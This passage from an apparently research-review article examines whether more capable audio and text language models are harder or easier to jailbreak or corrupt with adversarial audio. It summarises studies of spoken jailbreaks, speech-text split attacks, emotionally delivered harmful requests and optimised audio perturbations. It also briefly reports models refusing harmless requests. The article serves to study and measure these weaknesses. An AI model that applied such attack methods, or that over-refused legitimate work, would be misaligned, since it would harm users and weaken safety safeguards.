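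*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applies a similar test to jailbreaks. One set of harmful requests was no use for this test because 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the paper averages results over three published jailbreaks, which left no model with a perfect score. Capability then correlated with resistance to jailbreaks at +0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and at +0.34 (interval +0.03 to +0.60) across an enlarged set of 41. More capable text models may therefore be slightly harder to jailbreak, but the rise from +0.08 to +0.34 could be due to chance.

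No published audio study tests real jailbreaks on the dozens of models that this method needs. JALMBench's correlation of −0.13 with the average over attacks corresponds to about +0.13 on a scale where higher is safer. This is in line with the text results, but equally consistent with no relationship.

### Other differences between the models

A correlation across models can have the wrong sign if some third factor affects both capability and safety. The developer is an obvious candidate. Consider four invented models from two developers:

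| Developer | Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Small | 60% | 40% |
| P | Large | 70% | 45% |
| Q | Small | 80% | 10% |
| Q | Large | 90% | 15% |

Each developer's larger model is easier to attack than its smaller one, even though the correlation between capability and attack success across all four models is −0.81. The correlation is negative only because developer Q's models are both more capable and better trained to refuse. A company that used the overall figure to decide whether to upgrade from a developer's small model to its large one would wrongly expect the large one to be harder to attack.

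A model's safety does seem to depend substantially on who developed it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* adjusts models' safety ranks for capability and finds that the developer is associated with about 34% of the remaining variation on one safety measure and 57% on the other. Within single organisations, the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks averages +0.26, but it is positive for some organisations and negative for others.

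The audio evidence is just as mixed. The larger Voxtral and MOSS-Audio models are easier to attack than the smaller ones, while the larger Qwen2.5-Omni is safer than the smaller one. On VoiceBench, the larger of two Lyra models refuses 59.6% of harmful instructions and the smaller refuses 80.0%. The larger of two Ultravox v0.5 models refuses 98.7% and the smaller refuses 96.9%.

Safety training can also change between versions, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement in safety to capability. From version 1.0 to 1.5, VITA's average capability score on VoiceBench rose from 37.6 to 60.4, and its refusal rate rose from 26.7% to 97.7%. Better speech understanding alone seems unlikely to have produced such a large rise in refusals.

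Release date causes the same problem on a larger scale. JALMBench compares models from 2023, such as SpeechGPT, with others from 2025. Over those years developers improved speech understanding and learned more about refusal, so both abilities would have risen even if neither affected the other. A correlation found in one generation of models may also disappear in the next. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between capability and a measure of misaligned behaviour was −0.45 among the original 21 models and +0.07 among 19 added later.

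Such factors can be removed before calculating the correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) does this for ten text models in ten languages, a total of 100 combinations. In the raw scores, accuracy on general-knowledge questions correlates with attack success at −0.47, meaning that higher accuracy goes with fewer successful attacks. The correlation shrinks to −0.03 when the paper subtracts each model's average and each language's average from the scores. A model that is unusually accurate in a language, relative to both averages, is therefore little or no safer there. The raw correlation came from overall differences between models and between languages.

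The same method would suit audio well. Researchers could test each model on several languages, accents or noise levels, and measure clean accuracy and attack success under each condition. Comparing each model mainly with itself would keep its developer, training and release date the same.

Closed models are harder to compare because outsiders test the whole product, including any safety filters around the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a text benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have perfect safety scores of 1.00, but those scores come entirely from filters that blocked the requests before they reached the models. Scores for models judged on their own behaviour range from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Such filters tend to protect the most capable commercial systems, so they can create a link between capability and safety that doesn't reflect how the models themselves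 behave. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only open models, which left out the strongest voice assistants.

### Comparing attack success rates across models

Even with well-matched models, how researchers count successes can affect whether more capable models seem more or less vulnerable to attack. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published results for eight attacks on three text models, scored by several judges. The table shows the results for one of these attacks, which repeatedly rewrites the request, on the same 50 requests for each model.

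| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the reply | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| StrongREJECT criteria | 0% | 64% | 4% |

Qwen3-8B is the newest and most capable of the three models. It is the easiest to attack when success is judged by refusal phrases, but it is far safer than Vicuna-7B by StrongREJECT's stricter criteria. Vulnerability therefore rises with capability under the first measure and shows no clear trend under the second. Qwen3-8B is not safer against every attack under the stricter criteria, however. When an attack nests the request inside layers of fiction, Vicuna-7B has the highest success rate by refusal phrases (78%, compared with 72% for Qwen3-8B), while Qwen3-8B has the highest by StrongREJECT's criteria (50%, compared with 32%).

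Audio models are especially prone to this problem because weak ones give many replies that are neither refusals nor useful answers. Using two judges at least shows when a ranking depends on the choice of judge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) does this for text models, comparing two evaluators' verdicts on questions from several safety benchmarks.

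The number of attempts can matter as much as the judge. When Llama 2-7B was given each of the 50 requests once, with no jailbreak, neither judge in the table counted any response as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each request 100 times, with the same wording and a common default setting for randomness, the success rate rose to 100% by refusal phrases and 50% by StrongREJECT's criteria. Two studies that both report on "plain harmful requests" may therefore describe very different tests, and pooling their models would mix differences between models with differences in method.

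Researchers can't simply combine the results of JALMBench, VoiceBench and Omni-SafetyBench, because the three benchmarks score replies differently and count different requests. Part of the contrast between VITA-1.5's results on VoiceBench and Omni-SafetyBench therefore comes from the tests rather than the model.

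## Why might better understanding make a model easier or harder to attack?

Better understanding lets a model follow disguised requests that it would otherwise have missed, but it can also help the model detect that those requests are harmful. Attacks succeed more often if the ability to follow disguised requests grows faster than the ability to detect the harm in them, and less often if the reverse happens. Three invented models show how this could work for a single attack.

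| Model | Follows the disguised request | Refuses once it follows | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Middling | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Strong | 95% | 85% | 14% |

Models become easier to attack as capability rises from weak to middling, then harder to attack as it rises from middling to strong. A researcher who tested only one half of this range would see only one of these trends and draw the wrong general conclusion.

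### Attacks that depend on ability

Some jailbreaks require the model to decode the request, rebuild it from parts or keep track of an unusual layout before it can answer, so a model that can't do this can't comply.

ReNeLLM, the text jailbreak that relies on layout and punctuation, is harder for a model to decipher when a synthetic voice reads it aloud, because some of the layout is lost. In *The Alignment Curse*, published in February 2026, Chen and colleagues tested it on five omni-models. The table gives mean StrongREJECT scores for four of them. It also includes VoiceJailbreak, which puts the request in a short spoken story and requires little more than ordinary listening.

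| | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni | GPT-4o-audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM, typed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| ReNeLLM, spoken | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Spoken score as a share of typed | 42% | 58% | 84% | 86% |
| VoiceJailbreak, spoken | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues describe Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-audio as the most recent and capable models in their study, and suggest that stronger audio understanding lets these two recover the meaning of the spoken version. The third row supports this explanation: the spoken attack keeps about 85% of its typed score on these two models, but only about half on the Qwen2.5 models. Audio understanding can't be the whole explanation, though, because the typed attack also works better on the two stronger models.

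For VoiceJailbreak the pattern reverses. The two models that cope best with the difficult spoken format are also the hardest to fool with a simple story. This may be because all four models can follow the story but the stronger ones are better at recognising its purpose, or because the stronger models had more safety training.

A more capable model can be easier to attack even with plain harmful requests. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, played 350 harmful questions to two sizes of SALMONN, with a typed instruction to give detailed steps. The smaller model gave harmful answers in 52.1% of attempts and the larger in 68.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's many irrelevant replies. In support of this, the two text models underlying SALMONN gave harmful answers almost equally often (61.7% and 61.8%) when they received the same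 questions and instruction in writing. Without the instruction, however, the larger text model complied only about half as often as the smaller one.

Yang and colleagues also introduced SSJ, the attack that requires a model to combine speech with text. Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave harmful answers to plain typed requests, but did so in 10.5% of attempts when the whole puzzle was in text and in 43.2% when part of the request was in speech. A model that couldn't combine the two inputs would have been safe from this attack.

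JALMBench reports that GPT-4o-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and SpeechGPT partly resisted SSJ. GPT-4o-Audio, which had the best clean accuracy of the 12 models, probably refused. LLaMA-Omni and SpeechGPT scored near or below chance, so they may just have been unable to solve the attack's puzzle.

### Why text jailbreaks carry over to speech

Text-audio matching is how closely a model's internal representation of speech resembles its representation of the same words in text. Developers want close matching because it lets the model use what it learned from text to answer spoken questions. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that this similarity correlates strongly with how much performance a model loses when it receives speech instead of text. Better matching therefore tends to accompany better clean capability.

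Chen and colleagues argue that matching speech closely to text inside a model makes it easier to attack. They call this the alignment curse and support it with a theorem. If a spoken jailbreak produces nearly the same internal state as the typed version, the model will respond to both in nearly the same way, so attackers can reuse the many jailbreaks that already work in text.

The theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If spoken prompts produce internal representation *i* with probability *P*(*i*), and typed prompts produce it with probability *Q*(*i*), then

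KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) × ln(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

where the sum runs over all the representations. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

According to the theorem, if the KL divergence is below *d*, the chances of an unsafe answer to the spoken and typed prompts differ by at most √(*d*/2). The proof has four steps:

1. The later layers of the model are the same for speech and text, so a given representation leads to an unsafe answer with the same probability whichever kind of input produced it.
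2. The overall chance of an unsafe answer to speech is the average of that probability over the representations that speech produces. The same holds for text.
3. Two such averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of representations.
4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2).

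Suppose there are only two possible representations, and speech produces the first 60% of the time while text produces it 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02, so the limit is √(0.02/2), or about 0.10. If the first representation always leads to an unsafe answer and the second never does, speech gets unsafe answers 60% of the time and text 50%. This 10-point gap is about as large as the theorem allows.

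Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence for three text jailbreaks on two models. The table compares the resulting limits with the StrongREJECT scores. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated text jailbreak.

| Model | Attack | Estimated divergence | Largest gap allowed | Typed score | Spoken score | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
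| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | No limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | No limit | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | No limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | No limit | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

For ReNeLLM on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the formula gives a bound of √(3.33/2), or 1.29. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The theorem is informative only when the divergence is below 2.

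In both informative cases, the observed gaps (0.09 and 0.25) are within their limits. This is weaker support than it looks, because the theorem concerns the probability of an unsafe answer, while StrongREJECT scores are averages of graded ratings. The divergences are also estimates. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether a representation came from speech or text, after compressing each representation to 15 numbers to keep the estimates stable. Compression can hide differences between speech and text but can't create them, so the true divergence for PAP may be larger than 0.02 and the true limit higher than 0.10.

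The divergence also does not predict the size of the gap. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the divergence for ReNeLLM is 15 times that for AutoDAN-Turbo, yet the gaps are almost equal. On InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo has the smallest divergence and the largest gap. Chen and colleagues present close matching as sufficient for a jailbreak to carry over, but not as the only possible cause.

The closeness of two representations also depends on how it is measured. *Understanding the Modality Gap* found that in deeper layers, speech and text representations point in increasingly similar directions while the distance between them grows. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) argues that researchers need to study both how well a model's representations match and how its late layers form an answer. A model's representations can therefore match well on one measure without meeting the theorem's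 condition.

### Refusals carry over too

The theorem applies to any kind of answer, including a refusal. If typed requests get an unsafe answer with probability *e*, spoken versions get one with probability at most *e* + √(*d*/2). Chen and colleagues found that the divergence can also fall below 2 for plain harmful requests, which the models mostly refused whether typed or spoken. Close matching thus moves a model's safety on speech towards its safety on text, whether its safety on text is good or bad.

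In the extreme case, a pipeline transcribes speech perfectly, and its text model receives the same words whether a request is spoken or typed. Every jailbreak that works on text therefore carries over to speech, as does every refusal.

Even when the divergence is small, the theorem's guarantee can allow a large relative increase in unsafe answers. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of typed requests and the divergence is 0.02, the theorem allows up to 12% for spoken requests, six times as many. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did much better than that worst case, with mean scores of 0.02 for plain typed requests and 0.04 for plain spoken ones.

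Models can differ widely in how well their refusals carry over from text to speech. In JALMBench, plain harmful requests succeeded against LLaMA-Omni 9.6% of the time as text and 58.9% as audio. For Qwen2-Audio, the rates were 6.9% and 7.3%. Both models turn speech into continuous features, so the choice between continuous features and discrete tokens can't explain the difference.

Peng and colleagues looked for an explanation in each model's final layer, using t-SNE to plot the representations of harmless, harmful and jailbreak requests on a flat map that places similar items close together. LLaMA-Omni's typed requests formed separate groups, but its spoken requests all fell into one cluster, whatever their intent. Qwen2-Audio's different kinds of spoken request were clearly separated. The maps suggest that LLaMA-Omni's refusals failed on speech because the model did not distinguish harmful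 speech from harmless speech, at least in that layer. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the maps do not measure how large the separation is.

Rearranged, the theorem implies that a gap of *g* between speech and text requires a divergence of at least 2*g*². LLaMA-Omni's gap of 49.3 points therefore gives a rough lower bound of 0.49 on its mismatch. Qwen2-Audio's gap of 0.4 points requires almost no divergence, but that doesn't prove close matching, and *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* found weak matching in Qwen2-Audio. The model may have learned to refuse harmful speech separately from harmful text.

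Qwen2-Audio's rates for typed and spoken questions are also not always similar. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which added the typed instruction to give detailed steps, it gave harmful answers in 10.9% of attempts with typed questions and 28.1% with spoken ones. Their map shows a boundary between harmful and harmless speech, but it is tighter than the one for text. Qwen2-Audio's predecessor, Qwen-Audio, mixed harmful and harmless speech together and gave harmful answers to 56.7% of spoken attempts. Yang and colleagues list the same underlying language model for both versions, so this comparison is closer than the one between LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, though the developers changed more than one thing between versions.

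A model can distinguish harmful speech from harmless speech and still fail to refuse harmful requests. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2-Audio's internal states for the two were clearly separated in every layer they examined, yet the model refused only 62.0% of harmful spoken requests. It also refused 21.6% of harmless requests with similar wording. They then shifted the model's internal states along the average difference between harmful and harmless speech while it was answering, but this made the results worse and did not reduce harmful answers. Shifting the states along directions taken from written refusals did increase refusal, which suggests that the model's refusal behaviour still depends on what it learned from text.

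### Capability as protection

A more capable model might resist jailbreaks because it can recognize a harmful request that has been disguised. The strongest evidence comes from text. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking language model with a target model. Each attacker tried to get its target to answer 50 harmful requests, using four established methods with up to 25 attempts per request. Panfilov and colleagues had removed the attackers' refusals so that these models would take part.

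They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable than the target. Across most of the targets, the typical relationship was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

For an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest attacker in the study, this gives the following predictions.

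| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.9 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 85% | −1.2 | 5% |

On this evidence, a target becomes much harder to attack once it is more capable than its attacker. But if the attacker also improves to 85%, the gap returns to zero and the prediction to 31%. A new generation of models is therefore safer against old attackers than against attackers who use the same generation.

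Four early Llama models are clear exceptions to the relationship. They resisted attacks far better than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that their safety training is the reason. Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests. Safety training may explain part of the main trend too, because the study gave every target model the same safety instruction but could not equalise their training.

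Panfilov and colleagues cite two other findings from text models that are relevant to the explanation. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that highly capable models refused more consistently, while weak ones often failed to produce anything harmful because they were not useful enough. The invented table at the start of the section shows the same pattern. Zaremba and colleagues, also in 2025, found that attacks succeeded less often when a model used more computation for reasoning. This is better evidence that more reasoning protects a model, because it doesn't depend on comparing models from different developers.

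Whether these findings extend to audio depends on the attack. If a model matches speech and text closely, a persuasive jailbreak should work about as well spoken as typed, and the protection that a capability gap provides should carry over. There is less reason to expect that gap to protect against audio edits and optimised perturbations, which change the signal instead of trying to persuade the model.

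Evidence from audio models is mixed. Ceccatelli and colleagues tested models on spoken requests in one language or a mixture of two, and found that some of the models with the best speech understanding were among the easiest to attack. Voxtral and Gemini 2.5 Pro both understand speech well, but attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time against Voxtral and 4.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over all the language conditions.

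The average attack success rate also changed in different directions between model versions, falling from 12.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni to 8.6% for Qwen3-Omni but rising from 8.2% for Gemma 3n to 29.2% for Gemma 4. Gemma 3n's low rate may be partly due to empty replies, which the benchmark counts as refusals. If so, Google could have made the newer model easier to attack just by getting it to answer more reliably.

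*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* reports that between versions 3.0 and 3.1, the voice assistant's score rose from 78.7% to 82.3% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and from 91.8% to 95.0% on Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a model should decline. Because both scores rose in the same release, they don't show whether better understanding caused the safer behaviour. How models rank also depends on the safety test. GPT-Realtime-2 scored lower than Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime on Do-Not-Answer, at 88.6%, but passed a safety check on 96% of whole sessions, compared with 92% for Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime.

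### Experiments that change one factor

Most of these explanations rest on comparisons between different models, including the ReNeLLM results, the contrast between LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, and the capability-gap trend. Chen and colleagues varied the voice, speaking speed and speech synthesiser on one model and found that the divergence could stay below 2, but they didn't report how attack success changed with the divergence. A mathematical argument and a few consistent cases therefore support the idea that closer matching makes jailbreaks carry over, but no experiment has tested it by changing the matching alone.

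Better controlled experiments show that a model's tendency to refuse can change even when its audio encoder doesn't. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three models further on harmless recordings while leaving their audio encoders untouched. Before this training, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.6% of plain spoken requests. Afterward, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 87.1%, depending on which recordings were used. Because the encoder was the same in every case, differences in how it processed the sound can't explain the range.

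Roh and colleagues also examined the internal states of two of the models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. To measure a later version's tendency to refuse, they used the difference between the original model's internal states when it refused and when it complied. Training on audio weakened this tendency in the late layers. Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but had stopped acting on it. A written safety instruction brought harmful answers close to zero, which fits that conclusion. The internal measure is much more reliable for Audio Flamingo 3, which had originally complied with 40 requests, than for Qwen2.5-Omni, which had complied with one.

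Another comparison changed only the form of the training content. The table shows the share of plain spoken requests that received harmful answers.

| Model | Before training | After training on recordings | After training on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

Training on recordings did more damage to Audio Flamingo 3, while training on transcripts did more damage to Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues attribute this difference to how each model connects its audio encoder to its language model. The experiment shows that the form of the training data matters, but their explanation for the difference between the models again rests on comparing two designs.

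A clearer request can also be easier to refuse. Ceccatelli and colleagues added meaningless made-up words to harmful spoken requests, keeping all the original words. In eight of the nine models, the more made-up words there were, the less often the model refused and the more often it gave harmful answers. Making a request harder to understand can evidently disrupt refusal before it prevents a model from complying, which is why the middling model in the invented example is so vulnerable.

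A model's ability to hear how something is said, as well as the words, can make it easier to attack. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, gave Qwen2-Audio the same 95 harmful requests in different styles of delivery, using one synthetic voice and one attempt per request. The model gave harmful answers to 4 requests when they were typed and 4 when the voice was neutral. The number rose to 38 when the voice sounded panicked, 35 when it sounded angry and 32 when it spoke fast. Emotional wording in a flat voice produced only 11.

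A pipeline that passed on an accurate transcript would have treated all the deliveries alike. Sensitivity to tone is useful in ordinary conversation, but here it came with a weakness that tests on text would miss. The experiment doesn't show that Qwen2-Audio was responding to the speaker's emotion. Each style changed several features of the sound at once, and fast speech had nearly as large an effect as panic, so the model may have had less training in refusing speech that sounded like that.

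*SpeechGuard*, by Peri and colleagues, still provides the most direct test of how better understanding affects safety. A model with safety training on speech gave more safe answers if it had first learned to transcribe. The comparison didn't include disguised requests, where better hearing could just as well help the attacker.

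## Does higher clean accuracy protect a model from audio that corrupts its answers?

A model with higher clean accuracy starts with more correct answers, so it often still has more after an attack. But its correct answers are not reliably harder to overturn, and one very accurate model lost almost all of its correct answers.

### Measuring the damage

An attack cannot break an item that the model already answers wrongly. Adversarial accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly on the altered audio, and clean accuracy is normally its ceiling. (An alteration can occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one, so a measured score may creep above the ceiling.) Three other measures describe the loss:

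absolute drop = clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy

relative drop = absolute drop / clean accuracy

flip rate = correct answers that become wrong / answers that were correct at first

On four-option questions, researchers can also take the 25 points due to guessing off both accuracies and ask how much of the remainder survives. Take two new invented models, A and B:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Question it answers |
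|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 50% | How often is the model right on ordinary audio? |
| Adversarial accuracy | 60% | 45% | How often is it right under attack? |
| Absolute drop | 30 points | 5 points | How many more errors does it make per 100 questions? |
| Relative drop | 33% | 10% | What share of its accuracy does it lose? |
| Above-chance score kept | 54% | 80% | How much of its advantage over guessing survives? |

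Model A is the better choice for anyone who expects attacks and needs correct answers. Model B's accuracy falls less, but it started lower and could not have fallen by more than 50 points.

Model B may not be steadier than model A. Suppose the attack turned 15 of model B's 50 correct answers wrong and 10 of its 50 wrong answers right. Its accuracy would still drop by 5 points, but its flip rate would be 30%, close to model A's 33% if none of A's wrong answers became right. Only item-by-item results can show this. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) reports accuracy and a similar measure of how often a model keeps its clean-input behaviour when the input changes.

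Chance can also be too low a floor, because a model can beat it while barely using the audio, and an attack on the audio can do little to such a model. In *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025), a text-only model scored 48.3% on MMAU without audio. With that score as the floor, model A keeps only 28% of its advantage over the floor, while model B starts less than two points above it and ends below it.

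Higher clean accuracy can be a disadvantage on two-option questions, as *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out. If an alteration reverses 60% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a model with 90% clean accuracy falls to 42%, while one with 60% falls to 48%. This applies to indiscriminate alterations, because an attacker who knew the right answers would leave the model's wrong answers unchanged.

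Real models can also stay more accurate than others on imperfect data while losing more of their accuracy. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tested multimodal models on such data. The more accurate models tended to stay ahead, but several of them declined faster when the comparison accounted for their starting accuracy.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that robustness and accuracy can be incompatible, and proved it for a simple artificial task. A classifier must sort items into two classes using one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is right 95% of the time, and small changes to the input cannot reverse it. Each weak clue is barely better than chance, but their average is almost always right.

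Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 towards the correct class. A single clue favors the correct class about 51% of the time, while the average of all of them does so 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every clue by just 0.06 towards the wrong class, each mean becomes 0.03 in that direction, and the average is wrong 99.9% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% with or without the attack. To do better on clean data, it must overrule the strong clue whenever the weak clues disagree with it. But disagreement between the strong and weak clues is also what an attack usually produces, and there the strong clue is right. If the classifier's clean error rate is at most *δ* and the strong clue is right with probability *p*, then

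accuracy under attack ≤ *δ* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can score at most 76% under attack, and one with 99% can score at most 19%.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) is the main reply. The classes in the artificial task overlap, so the same input can belong to either. Yang and colleagues found that in four standard image datasets, differently labelled images were separated by at least three times the usual attack size, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. A gap of twice the attack size is enough for a perfectly accurate and robust classifier to exist. It could assign each image to the class of the nearest possible example, and an attack would be too small to change which class was nearest.

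Even if a model can be both accurate and robust, training one is a separate problem. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Yang and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Their most robust network reached 52.3% under attack and 84.7% on clean images. They attribute the remaining conflict between accuracy and robustness to the training methods. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces it to shortcuts, which are correlations that raise accuracy on familiar data but break when conditions change.

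The experiments on both sides used images, and the dispute is about what one training process can achieve. Even if Tsipras and colleagues were right about most real tasks, the more accurate of two existing audio models would not necessarily be the more fragile, because the models may also differ in size, data and design.

### Whisper under noise and under attack

The first clear test of this kind in speech used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of varied recordings and copes unusually well with noise. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) compared it with a SpeechBrain recogniser trained on far less speech. They added either white noise as powerful as the speech or a deliberate alteration about 3,000 times less powerful. Making the alteration required access to the model's internals, and any wrong transcript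 counted as a success. The table gives word error rates, which can exceed 100% when a recogniser adds words.

| Recogniser | Clean | White noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% |

Whisper small is the closest match to the SpeechBrain model in size and clean accuracy. It makes far fewer errors in white noise, but the two perform equally under attack. Any robustness to noise that Whisper gained from its training data did not carry over to deliberate changes to the audio.

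Within the Whisper family, though, the larger models do better both on clean speech and under attack. The small and large versions differ by only 0.4 points on clean speech but by 30 points under attack, so clean accuracy barely indicates how much more robust the larger version is.

The order changes again when the attacker tries to make the model transcribe a particular sentence. This attack succeeded on 14 of 17 recordings against Whisper large and 9 of 17 against Whisper small, but it needed stronger alterations to the audio for the large model.

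*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) still describes Whisper as highly vulnerable, and *GhostPrefix* (2026) cites a reusable attack that silences it more than 97% of the time. A pipeline that relies on Whisper for its transcripts inherits these errors.

### Audio-language models in 2026

The most striking result comes from *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacked a model that takes video, audio and text by changing only the audio. Accuracy on a set of questions about videos fell from 95.6% to 3.9%, so at least 95.9% of the initially correct answers must have become wrong. The high clean score did not protect the model, but it does rule out poor ability as an explanation for the failures.

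Aloufi and colleagues got a much milder result for Qwen2-Audio in the security part of their March 2026 evaluation. They used two attack methods to alter recordings of harmless questions and six categories of harmful request, then compared the model's replies with its replies to the original recordings. They measured similarity in meaning with an automatic score, on which identical texts score 1.

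| Average change in Qwen2-Audio's replies | Stronger, multi-step attack | Single-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the original reply | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Change in length, in words or tokens | −78.5 | −48.8 |

The paper concludes that the attacks mostly shortened and delayed the replies while leaving their meaning intact. That reading is too generous, because two replies can be very similar overall and still differ in the one fact that matters, such as a date or a name. The paper also doesn't measure how much two replies to the same unaltered recording differ, so some of the difference may be ordinary randomness. It reports that comprehension fell only slightly, but gives no accuracy figures from before and after the attacks.

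The attack was also weak. Aloufi and colleagues designed the alterations to fool a separate speech recogniser and then played the altered audio to Qwen2-Audio, so the results are little evidence of what an attacker with access to Qwen2-Audio itself could do.

In *SARA*, Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) provide a better comparison between models. They trained five open audio-language models to decide whether a recording is real or synthetic speech and to explain the verdict. They then tested the models on acoustic and wording changes. The acoustic changes were noise, stretching, echo and similar distortions, none optimised against the model. For the wording changes, a search replaced words in the script with near-synonyms until the verdict changed, and a synthetic voice read out the result.

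Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, at 98.2% and 97.0%. The table shows how they did on the items used for each attack.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, acoustic test | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Attack success rate, acoustic changes | 45.7% | 46.3% |
| Clean accuracy, wording test | 98.6% | 81.2% |
| Attack success rate, wording changes | 31.5% | 90.0% |

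If the attack success rate counts only items that the model first got right, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy under wording attacks is about 68% (0.986 × 0.685) and Audio Flamingo 3's is about 8%. Their difference in clean accuracy on the wording test explains little of this gap. With a British male voice, clean accuracy was 98.8% for Qwen2-Audio and 90.6% for Audio Flamingo 3, but the attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against Qwen2-Audio and 84.5% against Audio Flamingo 3.

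Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison. All the reworded clips were synthetic, so a model inclined to answer "fake" would look robust. The results also depended heavily on the training examples, which came from Qwen2-Audio in the main experiment. When Nguyen and colleagues used examples from Audio Flamingo 3 instead, the success rate of wording attacks on Qwen2-Audio fell from 31.5% to 3.9%, while its clean accuracy on the standard test fell only from 98.2% to 95.9%.

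Clean accuracy predicted robustness poorly for the other models as well. Across all five models, it ranged from 77.3% to 97.4% on the acoustic test, but the attack success rate varied only from 45.7% to 49.7%. Training Audio Flamingo 3 to reason before giving its verdict raised its clean accuracy from 94.5% to 97.4%, but the success rate of acoustic changes also rose, from 25.6% to 46.3%.

### False premises in speech

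An attacker can corrupt a model's answers without distorting the audio. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would accept that a recording contained a sound that was not there. Some questions were direct, such as whether a dog is barking, and others were leading, such as how many times the dog barks. In the audio version of the test, a synthetic voice at the start of the recording mentioned the absent sound, and the model then had to describe everything it heard or answer a leading question.

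The table shows how often six models accepted a missing sound that would have been plausible in the scene.

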